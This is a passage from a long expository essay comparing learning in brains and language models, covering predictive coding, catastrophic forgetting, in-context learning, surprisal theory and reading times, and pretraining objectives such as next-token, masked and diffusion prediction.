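Song and colleagues found the same advantage in larger networks, including one of 15 layers. It was clearest when the network had to learn from one example at a time, as animals do, instead of averaging over many. But the largest tests used small standard collections of images, and letting the activity settle before each change takes a lot of computing.

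Their evidence that people learn this way comes from earlier experiments. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the screen was blue and in the other when it was red. Later the researchers occasionally combined the red screen with the force from the blue trials. Afterwards people behaved differently on blue trials, even though the screen had just been red. In the predictive-coding network, the familiar force partly activated the hidden unit for the blue context, so that unit's connections changed. In the network trained by backpropagation, that unit stayed inactive and its connections did not change.

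The match is impressive for such a simple model, but prospective configuration isn't the only possible explanation. A person might instead infer that the "blue" situation has returned and learn about it, and models of that kind of inference already explained the data. If Song and colleagues are right, though, the brain reduces its errors without following the gradient of the prediction loss. That would rule out the strict claim of a shared mechanism, but not Rothschild's looser version, gradual adjustment driven by error.

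### Signals in the dendrites of mice

For most of this period, nobody had observed neuron-specific errors in a learning animal. In ordinary learning, researchers don't know which neurons should become more active, so they can't tell whether a signal is pushing a neuron the right way. In a study published in February 2026, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues solved this problem by choosing which neurons should become more active.

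According to MIT, the researchers connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. Activity in some of these neurons moved the display towards a sugary reward, and activity in the others moved it away. Within a week, the mice learned to activate the first group and keep the second quiet. As the mice learned, the researchers used a microscope to record activity in the neurons' cell bodies and dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. Theorists had long suspected that error signals might arrive at the dendrites. During learning, the dendrites of the two groups received opposing signals. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

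The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from a broadcast reward, since a shared signal would not have opposite effects in the two groups. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because feedback alignment and prospective configuration would also send different signals to different neurons. Backpropagation predicts the size of each neuron's error as well as its direction, and comparing two opposing groups mainly tests the direction. The chosen neurons also acted directly on the display, so the experiment doesn't show whether the brain can pass an error further back, to neurons that affect the outcome only through others, which is the problem backpropagation solved for hidden units. Part of the signal may also have come from the mouse's attempt to correct itself.

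### Forgetting, and a second memory

Even if the brain could do something like backpropagation, it would face another difficulty, which is that new learning can erase old learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1, such as 3 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. According to a 1999 review by Robert French, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten rounds, and to zero by round 15.

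McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on a version of a 1959 memory experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs, then a second list with the same first words and different partners. After learning the second list, people still remembered about half of the first, while the network retained almost none of it.

This effect, called catastrophic interference, comes from shared connections, as did the over-regularised verbs in Rumelhart and McClelland's network. The old sums don't appear during training on the second set, so they produce no errors to counteract the changes that ruin them. The network can learn both sets if the trainer mixes them. Developers mix sources thoroughly in pretraining, but an animal has to take its experiences in the order they happen.

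James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain uses two complementary learning systems to learn new things without losing old ones. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly. Its patterns of activity overlap very little, so a new memory does little damage to old ones. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which allow it to pick up what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time, mixed with other material.

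They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about birds and fish. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and doesn't fly, it learned quickly but its knowledge of other animals got worse. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the other animals, but it retained its earlier knowledge. The theory also explains why damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories but spares much older ones, which the cortex has had time to absorb. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had reported that groups of hippocampal neurons that were active together while rats explored tended to be active together again in the sleep that followed.

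The slow system is perhaps the most plausible place in the brain for something resembling gradient descent, because replay could give a slow, error-driven learner the varied training it needs. But it depends on a fast system, the hippocampus, that works differently. A language model has no hippocampus, and developers who train a finished model on new material often mix in some of the old material as replay. Researchers at Princeton found that a model trained on a child-scale amount of language also needed replay. Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration also reduced forgetting when they alternated between two sets of images, but they expect the brain to need separate protection for older memories.

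In 2026, companies still mostly avoided the problem by fixing a model's parameters before release and later replacing the model with a new version. Chat programs that appeared to remember a user generally kept notes as text and inserted them into later prompts, without changing the model. The code editor Cursor was a partial exception. Its developers reported in 2025 that they updated its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. These updates still came from a separate training process that used many people's data, so the model was not learning directly from its own conversation.

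### Whether pretraining corresponds to a lifetime or to evolution

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, proposes that pretraining corresponds to human evolution and in-context learning to the learning of an individual. He thinks it is a mistake to match gradient descent to what a person does between birth and adulthood, as the comparison has so far. People learn a skill from a few examples, don't suddenly lose their other skills when they do, and have no separate training phase, all of which seem to count against the idea that language models learn as people do. Like pretraining, evolution was slow, used an enormous amount of experience, and could lose old abilities while acquiring new ones.

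He also argues mathematically that, under some simplifying assumptions, the average change in an inherited trait from one generation to the next follows the gradient of fitness, so natural selection is a kind of gradient method. Backpropagation is just a far more efficient way of finding the direction of the gradient.

Buckman himself raises the problem that language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. The nine billion parameters of the "7B" K2 model take up 18 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A reader of his essay replied that most of those parameters are probably unnecessary and that the real core of the model is much smaller. That may be true, but it doesn't make what the model contains any more similar to what the genome contains.

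What a model learns in pretraining is a more serious problem for the comparison with evolution. It learns that Paris is the capital of France and that the past tense of "go" is "went". No genome contains such facts, and every English-speaking child has to learn the verb. Evolution could at most have provided a brain that learns them easily. If pretraining corresponds only to evolution, then in-context learning has to correspond to everything a child learns, including a first language, and has to start from a model that knows no language. Nobody uses in-context learning like that. It works as well as it does because the model has already learned the language and most of the facts in pretraining.

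Pretraining seems to give a network both general abilities that people partly inherit and knowledge that they acquire by living among other people. *Do Large Language Models Learn to Human-Like Learn?* (2024) treats the evolution of the brain as a form of pretraining, but proposes that models might learn from text that people have written how to learn as people do.

Evolution may explain why a child needs less language data than a model, as defenders of the comparison can argue, but that would not show that the child and the model use data in the same way. Our ancestors' experience before language included no words, and most of their later experience left no trace of any particular sentence in the genome.

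### In-context learning as a second kind of learning

Buckman's proposal also raises the question of what in-context learning is. Some researchers have suggested that it is implicit gradient descent, carried out in the network's activity while its parameters stay fixed. If so, the model would use the same procedure to learn slowly in training and quickly in context.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave the best-known argument for this in 2022. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the number that goes with 3. A simple learner could predict y as w × x, start with w at 0, and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. The learner then predicts 3, which is closer to the correct answer, 6, than its initial prediction of 0.

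Attention, which combines information from different parts of a language model's prompt, can reach the same answer without storing w. In a simplified form, it compares the new input with each earlier one by multiplying them, and uses the results to weight the earlier answers: 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks with this kind of attention on many such problems, and the networks learned to solve them this way.

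*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that the result says little about real language models. The exact match held for a single layer of simplified attention. With ordinary attention, which turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, the networks no longer matched gradient descent. For networks with several simplified layers, von Oswald and colleagues found a match only with a modified procedure that has an extra adjustable number. They also trained their networks specifically to solve such problems from examples, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

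The tasks differ as well. When somebody prompts a model with three countries and their capitals and then asks about Germany, the model already has the answer from pretraining, and the examples mainly show what kind of answer is wanted. It's hard to see what loss the network would be reducing. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real language models in 2023 and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples. The theory shows that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, but there is little reason to think that language models ordinarily use a prompt this way.

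Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested a weaker claim, that in-context learning depends on some kind of error, using a test from research on people. Someone who has just heard "The doctor gave a book to the judge" is more likely to describe the next event as "sent a letter to the professor" instead of "sent the professor a letter". This effect, called structural priming, is stronger when the first sentence's structure is unusual for its verb, a pattern known as the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" appears more often in the other form, "gave the judge a book", so "gave a book to the judge" has a larger effect than the same form with a verb that normally takes it. Learning from prediction errors would explain this, because a more surprising sentence should change people more. The verb's usual preference should make no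 difference if the first sentence just leaves its structure active in memory for a while.

Zhou and colleagues put a first sentence in the prompt and measured how it changed the probability of a second one, using 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs. As a check, they also trained the smallest GPT-2 model on single sentences by gradient descent, and the inverse frequency effect appeared, as expected. Without training, all seven models showed ordinary priming, but the three GPT-2 models did not show the inverse frequency effect, and the three Llama 2 models showed it reliably only in some conditions. GPT-3, the largest at 175 billion parameters, showed it clearly when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave her a book", but less reliably otherwise. The effect was fairly small. In the pronoun sentences, going from a verb that never takes one form to a verb that always does changed GPT-3's probability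 for the second sentence by about 0.08, compared with about 0.18 for switching the form of the first sentence.

They conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. This conclusion depends on an assumption from psychology, that only an error-driven mechanism can produce the effect, and the assumption looks doubtful. Suppose half of all writers are formal and half are informal. With "give", formal writers use "gave a book to the judge" 30 per cent of the time and informal writers 10 per cent. With another verb, formal writers use the same form 97 per cent of the time and informal writers 90 per cent. Seeing the form with "give" should raise a reader's estimate that the writer is formal from 50 to 75 per cent, while seeing it with the other verb should raise it only to 52 per cent. The reader will then expect more of the same form after the surprising sentence than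 after the ordinary one, without having calculated any prediction error. A network that had learned to infer a writer's habits from text, which would help it predict the next token, would behave the same way.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that identifying the mechanism would require looking inside the models. The human results call for the same caution, because they could also come from inference about a speaker's habits. But both explanations require listeners to have some expectation about a sentence's form before they hear it.

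## Whether people predict the next word, from 2001

In 2001 the linguist John Hale proposed that words take longer to read when they are less probable in context. Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008, and psychologists now call it surprisal theory. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, which is the same as a language model's loss on that word. Researchers usually use base 2, which gives surprisal in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and "stove", with its probability of 0.245 after "She put the kettle on the", has about 2 bits.

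Surprisal theory is about how people read, not how they learn a language. Most of the experiments since 2001 have recorded adults reading or listening to a language they already knew, so they can help show whether people predict the next word, but not whether people learn from wrong predictions.

### From surprisal to reading time

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, recount that Hale took his probabilities from a parser, a program that works out the possible grammatical structures of a sentence as each word comes in. Levy treated reading as a problem of allocating limited resources. In his account, a reader spreads belief over many possible structures at once and has to redistribute it when a new word rules some out. The word's difficulty depends on how much belief the reader has to redistribute.

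This amount equals the surprisal. Suppose someone has read "The hiker found the dog" and assigns a probability to every way the sentence could continue to its end. In most continuations the hiker has come across a dog, but in a few he has realised something about it, as in "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." The next word is "was", and the continuations that begin with "was" had a total probability of 5 per cent. The reader rules out the others and multiplies the probability of each remaining continuation by 20, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a set of beliefs has moved, is the average logarithm of these multipliers, weighted by the new probabilities. Every multiplier is 20, so the relative entropy is log 20, or 4.3 bits. The surprisal of "was" is −log 0.05, which is also 4.3 bits.

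The calculation uses only the share of probability that remains, which is the probability of the word, so it doesn't depend on which structures the reader had in mind. Any program that assigns probabilities to words can therefore be used, and most researchers now use language models.

If reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 should slow a reader as much as a fall from 0.01 to 0.005, because each halving adds one bit of surprisal. If reading time depended linearly on the probability itself, the first fall would have 50 times the effect of the second. Nathaniel Smith and Levy argued for the logarithmic relationship in 2013, and later analyses with large models have mostly agreed, though Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also cite work that supports the linear one.

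It is well established that people look longer at words with higher surprisal, and that these words produce a larger N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, according to the review *Prediction in reading*. But a probable word could be quick to read because the reader had prepared for it, or because it is easy to fit into the sentence once it arrives. To separate these explanations, researchers looked for signs of a word in the brain before the person had heard it.

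### Brain activity before a word begins

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well the activity inside 43 language models could predict recordings of people's brain activity for the same sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, and the researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. The following year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a podcast. Using a language model's numerical representation of each word, they could partly predict the patients' brain activity from the moments before the word was spoken.

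Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued that matching activity in a language model and the brain is not enough to show that both predict the next word. A network that learns to predict text has to discover many features of language, such as word classes and topics, and the brain may use the same features for some other purpose. They showed that representations useful for a wide range of other language tasks also matched the brain well, so the match might reflect general usefulness rather than prediction in particular.

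Their objection is weaker against brain activity that comes before the word, but two studies from 2026 offer another explanation for that activity. Neighbouring words are statistically related, so a listener's brain response to "kettle" also carries some information about "boil", which often comes soon after it. An analysis could pick up this relation even if the listener predicted nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that such dependencies can explain the early activity. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reanalysed published recordings and concluded that listeners were not activating the coming word in advance, though the journal's editors called the evidence for this conclusion incomplete. The early activity is therefore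 no longer good evidence for prediction, but neither study shows that the brain doesn't predict.

Prediction may also depend on grammar. Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, measured the magnetic fields of people's brains as they listened to speech. They calculated the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, and checked how closely the brain's response followed it. The response to surprisal was significantly stronger for morphemes inside a phrase than for those just after a phrase boundary, and the size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to English stories showed the same pattern.

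The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (ESI, 2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt that took part in the research, says the result shows that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. The researchers think that because working memory is limited, the brain predicts less well across phrase boundaries to save effort. In a separate task, people guessed the next morpheme, and their guesses agreed with a language model's about as well after a phrase boundary as within a phrase. So people seem to have the knowledge to predict across these boundaries, but may not fully use it while listening. The pretraining loss, by contrast, counts every token equally, wherever it falls in a phrase.

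### Readers who go back

Garden-path sentences are a hard test for surprisal theory. Readers first assume one structure and then have to adopt another, as in "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." If the difficulty comes entirely from updating beliefs, surprisal should predict its size.

Earlier experiments suggested that surprisal doesn't explain how difficult some sentences are to read. In *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2023) used a common method in which readers press a button to reveal each word. They found that surprisal underestimated the difficulty of most constructions they tested. But a slow button press doesn't show whether the reader was struggling with the word itself or trying to work out what had gone wrong earlier in the sentence.

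In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) displayed whole sentences and tracked readers' eyes. Their 368 participants each read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones from news, magazines and fiction. One test sentence was "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Readers tend to assume the suspect showed somebody the file until they reach "deserves". The comparison sentence had "that" after "showed", which prevents the mistake.

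The researchers calculated surprisal with 409 versions of language models, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters. With each version, they used the ordinary sentences to estimate how reading changes with each extra bit of surprisal, then used that rate to predict the extra difficulty in the test sentences. If surprisal explains difficulty everywhere, the same rate should apply to the test sentences. The table gives the averages for the three main types of garden-path sentence, compared with versions of the same sentences that prevent the mistake.

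| Effect of the misleading structure | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word, when the eyes then moved forward | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Time on the key word, when the eyes then moved back | +51 ms | +6 ms |
| How often the eyes moved back from the key word | +92% | +8% |
| Time before getting past the key word, when the eyes moved back | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| The same for the word after it | +584 ms | +29 ms |

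When readers kept going, surprisal accounted for most of the slowdown. But in one type of sentence, people slowed by 33 milliseconds on the word after the key word, while GPT-2's surprisal predicted only 11. When readers went back to earlier words, all 409 models predicted much too small a slowdown, even for the time readers spent on the key word before their eyes left it.

No other formula based on surprisal would solve the problem, as long as difficulty rises with surprisal, because words with the same surprisal would still have the same predicted difficulty. Timkey and colleagues compared garden-path words with words from ordinary sentences that had the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back from the following word, they took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to get past that word in garden-path sentences and 802 in ordinary ones.

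Slightly different probabilities would not be enough either. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the key word's surprisal would have to be about 34 bits higher in the misleading sentence than in the comparison sentence to predict the low end of the longest delay. That would make the word about 17 billion times as probable in the comparison sentence. The model behind this estimate assigned no word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits.

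Language models may fail here because they can keep several grammatical structures open at once, whereas people commit to one. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) calls this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis. Timkey and colleagues included ten models that explicitly tracked grammatical structures, with a limit of between one and 1,000 at a time, but the limit made little difference. Larger models and models trained on more text predicted even smaller effects, so the much larger systems of 2026 are unlikely to do better.

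Timkey and colleagues think surprisal measures how hard it is to recognise a word, and perhaps to fit it into the sentence when this goes smoothly. They treat going back to earlier words as a separate process of repair, which begins when the reader notices that something has gone wrong. This fits the results of Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) in *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis of “noisy-channel garden-path” sentences*. They gave people sentences that seemed well formed until a late word made sense only if an earlier one was a mistake. Readers' eyes went back to the places where a mistake was likely, which a surprisal value doesn't identify.

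The question isn't completely settled. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a neural language model can explain these effects. One such model would be enough to show that the theory can accommodate garden-path sentences. But a good model of readers would also have to get ordinary sentences right with the same rate per bit, and none of the 409 models could do both.

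### Why better predictors can be worse models of readers

People are not very good at predicting the next token. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 people to guess it repeatedly in passages of web text, and they were right 29 per cent of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 49 per cent of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters was right 36 per cent of the time. The task was probably harder for people because it was unfamiliar and many tokens are fragments of words. But the gap is large, and it has presumably grown, because later models predict text better than GPT-3.

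At first, language models that predicted the next word more accurately also modelled readers better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how, from around 2022, further gains in accuracy beyond a certain point made a model's surprisal match reading times less well. The newer models gave high probabilities to words that still slowed readers down.

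Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. One is memory for the training text. A large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where Elvis was born. Models especially underestimate how hard proper names like this are for people to read, and larger models do so more. Developers also train these models on far more text than any person encounters. The other is memory for the current text. If a passage appears twice, a model can give the words of the second copy a probability close to 1. People read the second copy faster than the first, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word.

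Researchers have partly confirmed this diagnosis by weakening the models. Models trained on less text match reading times better, and so do models with limited access to earlier words, although not every study agrees on the second point. But when Timkey and colleagues tested two models that randomly lost parts of the context, both still underestimated how much people reread. So there seem to be two separate problems. On ordinary text, a large model has been trained on too much text and has access to too much of the context to be a good stand-in for a reader. Garden-path sentences also require repair, which surprisal doesn't capture even when it comes from a weak model.

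Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation for the first problem. They suggest that reading time depends more on simple n-gram statistics, which record how often short sequences of words occur, than on the complex patterns that large models learn. The models whose probabilities were closest to n-gram statistics also best matched eye-tracking data.

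### Asking people for their predictions

The cloze task, in which people read an unfinished sentence and supply the next word, measures prediction more directly than reading time does. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the Pythia family of models with answers to 3,085 such sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. Larger models matched people's answers better, although they predict reading times less well.

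One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People's most common answer was "hive", followed by "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The five most probable continuations from a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". Those from the largest model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, included "colony" and what were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". But even this model's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's answers. It gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people had chosen.

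The larger models also depended less on n-gram statistics. The correlation with the statistics of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the largest. People's answers correlated only weakly with them, at 0.18. Combined with Michaelov and Levy's result, this suggests that filling a gap and reading draw on different knowledge. Someone filling a gap has time to think about what would make sense. A reader usually spends about a quarter of a second on a word, and how quickly they recognise it may depend mainly on which words commonly appear together. If so, a model could match people's considered guesses and still predict their reading speed poorly, because people don't have a single set of next-word probabilities for it to match.

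People also give a range of answers, and *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) tested whether models reproduce it. The study used passages in which about 40 people had guessed each next word, and measured the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0, for identical, to 1, for no overlap. Two groups of people were 0.44 apart on average, partly because small groups differ by chance. GPT-2 was 0.61 from people, and the much larger Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.81 from them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jacobs and Grobol, because the Mistral model had also been post-trained to follow instructions, and the Pythia models had not.

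Training the two models further on the original passages, with one correct next word each time, hardly changed these distances. Training them on everything people had guessed reduced the distance to 0.55 for GPT-2 and 0.50 for Mistral. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model what writers wrote next, which differs from what readers expected because only the writer knows what the sentence is going to be about.

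### Whether surprisal explains anything

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that a surprisal value from a language model is not a theory of reading. Hale's original proposal specified the grammatical structures a reader was assumed to consider. A surprisal value from a language model does not specify them, and researchers often choose the model simply because it fits the data best.

To show that models are not interchangeable, they looked at what GPT-2 and a Pythia model of similar size would predict at each stage of their internal processing. The final probabilities were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92 for the words people had suggested, but the earlier predictions differed. Pythia's top candidates were mostly strings of brackets and symbols at first and became real words only later, while many of GPT-2's were real words throughout. Two models can produce nearly the same surprisal in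 different ways, so we can't tell from a match with reading times which of them, if either, works as a reader does.

They also point to a mistake in the original release of the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading times cited in over 120 papers. Its self-paced reading times were misaligned by one position, yet researchers using it still found that surprisal predicted difficulty. The mistake matters less than it might seem, because the difficulty of a word often shows up in the reading time of the next one. Oh and Linzen also found their reversal in eye-tracking data from newspaper editorials, so it doesn't depend on this corpus. Still, the mistake shows how easily surprisal can fit data without helping researchers understand much about what the reader is doing.

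Buxó-Lugo and colleagues criticise Timkey's study, among others, for treating models as interchangeable. The criticism seems less fair in this case. A few models may fit reading times for many reasons, but when 409 models with different designs all fail on the same measure by a wide margin, it is more reasonable to blame their shared use of surprisal as the only source of difficulty.

### Whether prediction errors teach people language

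All of these experiments tested prediction in people who already know the language. Timkey and colleagues mention that predicting words may be one of the basic signals children use to learn the structure of a language, but their study doesn't test this. A reader who is slow to get past "deserves" might learn something about the verb "show", or might work out the sentence without learning anything about the verb.

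To find out, researchers have to measure what people know after an error. One example is structural priming, in which an unusual sentence form affects the sentences people produce next more than a common one does, but this could also happen because people infer a speaker's habits. Other researchers have compared prediction with feedback as ways of learning an artificial language. Two studies of word learning come closer to a child's situation, but their results conflict.

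In 2019 Tracy Reuter, Arielle Borovsky and Casey Lew-Williams tracked children's eyes as they heard sentences that led them to expect a familiar object. Some of the sentences ended instead with a new word for an unfamiliar object. Children learned the new words better if they had looked towards the expected object and then quickly redirected their attention, as we would expect if learning is driven by prediction errors. But the study compared different children, and those who are quick to predict and to correct themselves may also be better at learning words for other reasons.

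In a 2021 study, Chiara Gambi, Martin Pickering and Hugh Rabagliati varied the strength of the expectation. Adults remembered a new word better when it violated a stronger expectation. Children between two and four also used the sentence to decide what the new word meant, so they did have expectations, but the strength of those expectations did not affect what they remembered.

The result for children counts against the idea that people learn language from prediction error, because children of this age are learning so much language, but it does not rule the idea out. Remembering an object's name after one or two examples may depend on the fast memory system of the hippocampus, while grammar could still be learned through very small corrections over millions of sentences. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a single session.

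## Choosing what a language model is trained to predict, from 2018

By 2018, prediction had become the usual way to train language models, but developers still had to decide what a model should predict. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released in June of that year, to predict the next token. Google trained BERT, released in October, to fill in words hidden in the middle of a text. If both tasks lead to much the same knowledge of language, then predicting the next word can't be essential to acquiring it, at least for networks. Otherwise, anyone who thinks people learn language by prediction has to specify what people predict.

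### Why developers score probabilities

Both models were trained to minimise the loss from the kettle example, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. One practical advantage is that the text supplies the right answers, as it did for Elman's network. Manning describes how GPT gets nine training examples from one sentence by predicting the word that follows each of nine stretches of it.

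The loss is also smooth, meaning that it responds to very small changes. In the kettle example, the model gave "table" a probability of 0.665 and the true word, "stove", 0.245. A step a tenth as large as the one in that example would raise "stove" to 0.271 and reduce the loss from 1.41 to 1.31. "Table" would still be the model's first choice, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see no improvement.

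The logarithm also makes accurate probabilities the best policy. Suppose "yes" follows a certain kind of question 70 per cent of the time and "no" follows the rest of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of

0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.611

If it gives "yes" 0.9 instead, the average is

0.7 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.765

Exaggerating the probability of "yes" lowers the loss a little each time the answer is "yes" and raises it a lot each time the answer is "no". More generally, if the true probability is p and the model assigns q, the average loss changes with q at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q. This rate is zero only when q equals p, where the average loss is lowest. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores don't have it. If the penalty were the probability given to the wrong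 answer, and the true probability were 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.

Other scores are proper too, including one based on squared error, but logarithms have the further advantage of turning products into sums. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trace this way of dividing up a text to Claude Shannon's 1951 work.

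The same sum measures how far a model can compress a text. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, an efficient code can transmit each token in a number of bits equal to its surprisal. In the yes-or-no example, each answer takes 0.88 bits with the accurate probabilities and 1.10 bits with the overconfident ones, which is more than the one bit needed to write down "yes" or "no" without a model. The loss of 0.95 at which the K2 team's monitor sent an alert corresponds to 1.37 bits per token, while a typical English token takes about 35 bits to store as plain text. Anything the model learns that improves its predictions shortens the code, whether it is a grammatical rule, a fact about kettles or a common spelling mistake.

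However, these are probabilities of text, not of what the text describes. If 70 per cent of writers repeat a myth and 30 per cent correct it, the model with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 0.7. Manning's chapter also warns that the objective favours plausible text over true text.

### Gaps, next words and several words at once

The table shows what the main objectives would ask of a model, using the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove".

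| Objective | What the model receives | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next token (GPT) | She put the kettle on the | stove |
| Masked words (BERT) | She put the (hidden) on the stove | kettle |
| Several tokens at once | She put the kettle | on, the, stove |
| Diffusion over text | She (hidden) the (hidden) on (hidden) stove | put, kettle, the |
| Representations | She put the (hidden) on the stove | the numbers another network uses to represent "kettle" |

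BERT's developers selected about 15 per cent of the tokens for prediction. The model could use the words on both sides of a gap, which helps with tasks such as classifying a finished review. But only the selected tokens counted towards the loss, so each passage provided less training than it did for GPT, which had a target at every position. Filling isolated gaps is also not a natural way to write, whereas GPT could write by adding one token at a time. This suited developers who wanted models to produce text, and next-token prediction became the standard. It is also closer to the situation of a child listening to speech, who can't hear the rest of the sentence before guessing the next word.

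Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel showed in 2024 that a single network can learn both to predict the next token and to fill gaps in text. Their model, GPT-BERT, won a competition for models trained on small amounts of text. *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method* (Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed, 2025) explains that GPT-BERT always predicts a token from the position just before it, even when filling a gap, so both tasks use the same parameters in the same way. The best mixture of the two tasks isn't settled. Fysikoudi and colleagues got their best overall results with equal shares, whereas Charpentier and Samuel had done best with unequal ones.

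In a much larger study in 2025, Samuel and Charpentier trained 50 models of 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. Some models received 32 billion tokens of different text, and others received a smaller text repeated up to 128 times. The gap-filling task hid a randomly varying share of the tokens. Combining gap-filling with left-to-right prediction worked best overall at every level of repetition, although with up to about 16 repetitions a small share of gap-filling made almost no difference to left-to-right performance. Models trained on gap-filling for as little as 1/256 of their training did better on tests that used the context on both sides than models trained only on gap-filling. A network can evidently learn most of what it needs for one task by training on the other.

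Models can also be trained to predict several tokens at once. In 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues added extra outputs to a network so that it predicted the next token and a few after it. They hoped the network would learn to represent where a passage was going, which predicting the next token often doesn't require. The extra predictions can also speed up text generation, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among the large models that use the method.

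*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes the usual form of multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts each of the coming tokens separately and multiplies the probabilities. If half of writers would continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", this gives "New Angeles" a probability of a quarter. Small models also seem to have difficulty predicting the extra tokens. *LightMTP* (2026) reports that Gloeckle and colleagues found the method hurt models with fewer than about three billion parameters. *KORMo* (2025), which documents an open Korean model, compared multi-token and next-token prediction in a small model under identical conditions, and next-token prediction scored about two percentage points higher.

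More recent proposals make the task less demanding. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes models that predict the order of later tokens, or a compressed summary of what follows. *LightMTP* trains the network to predict its own later internal states, and reports that this doesn't reduce the network's performance on general language tests.

### Diffusion and scarce text

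Diffusion language models generate text by predicting hidden tokens, the task BERT was trained on. In training, the program hides anything from a few tokens to all of them, and the network predicts the hidden ones. To generate text, the network starts with every position hidden and fills in tokens over many rounds, usually beginning with the ones it predicts most confidently. It is fast because it can fill in several tokens per round. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites openly available diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable next-token models.

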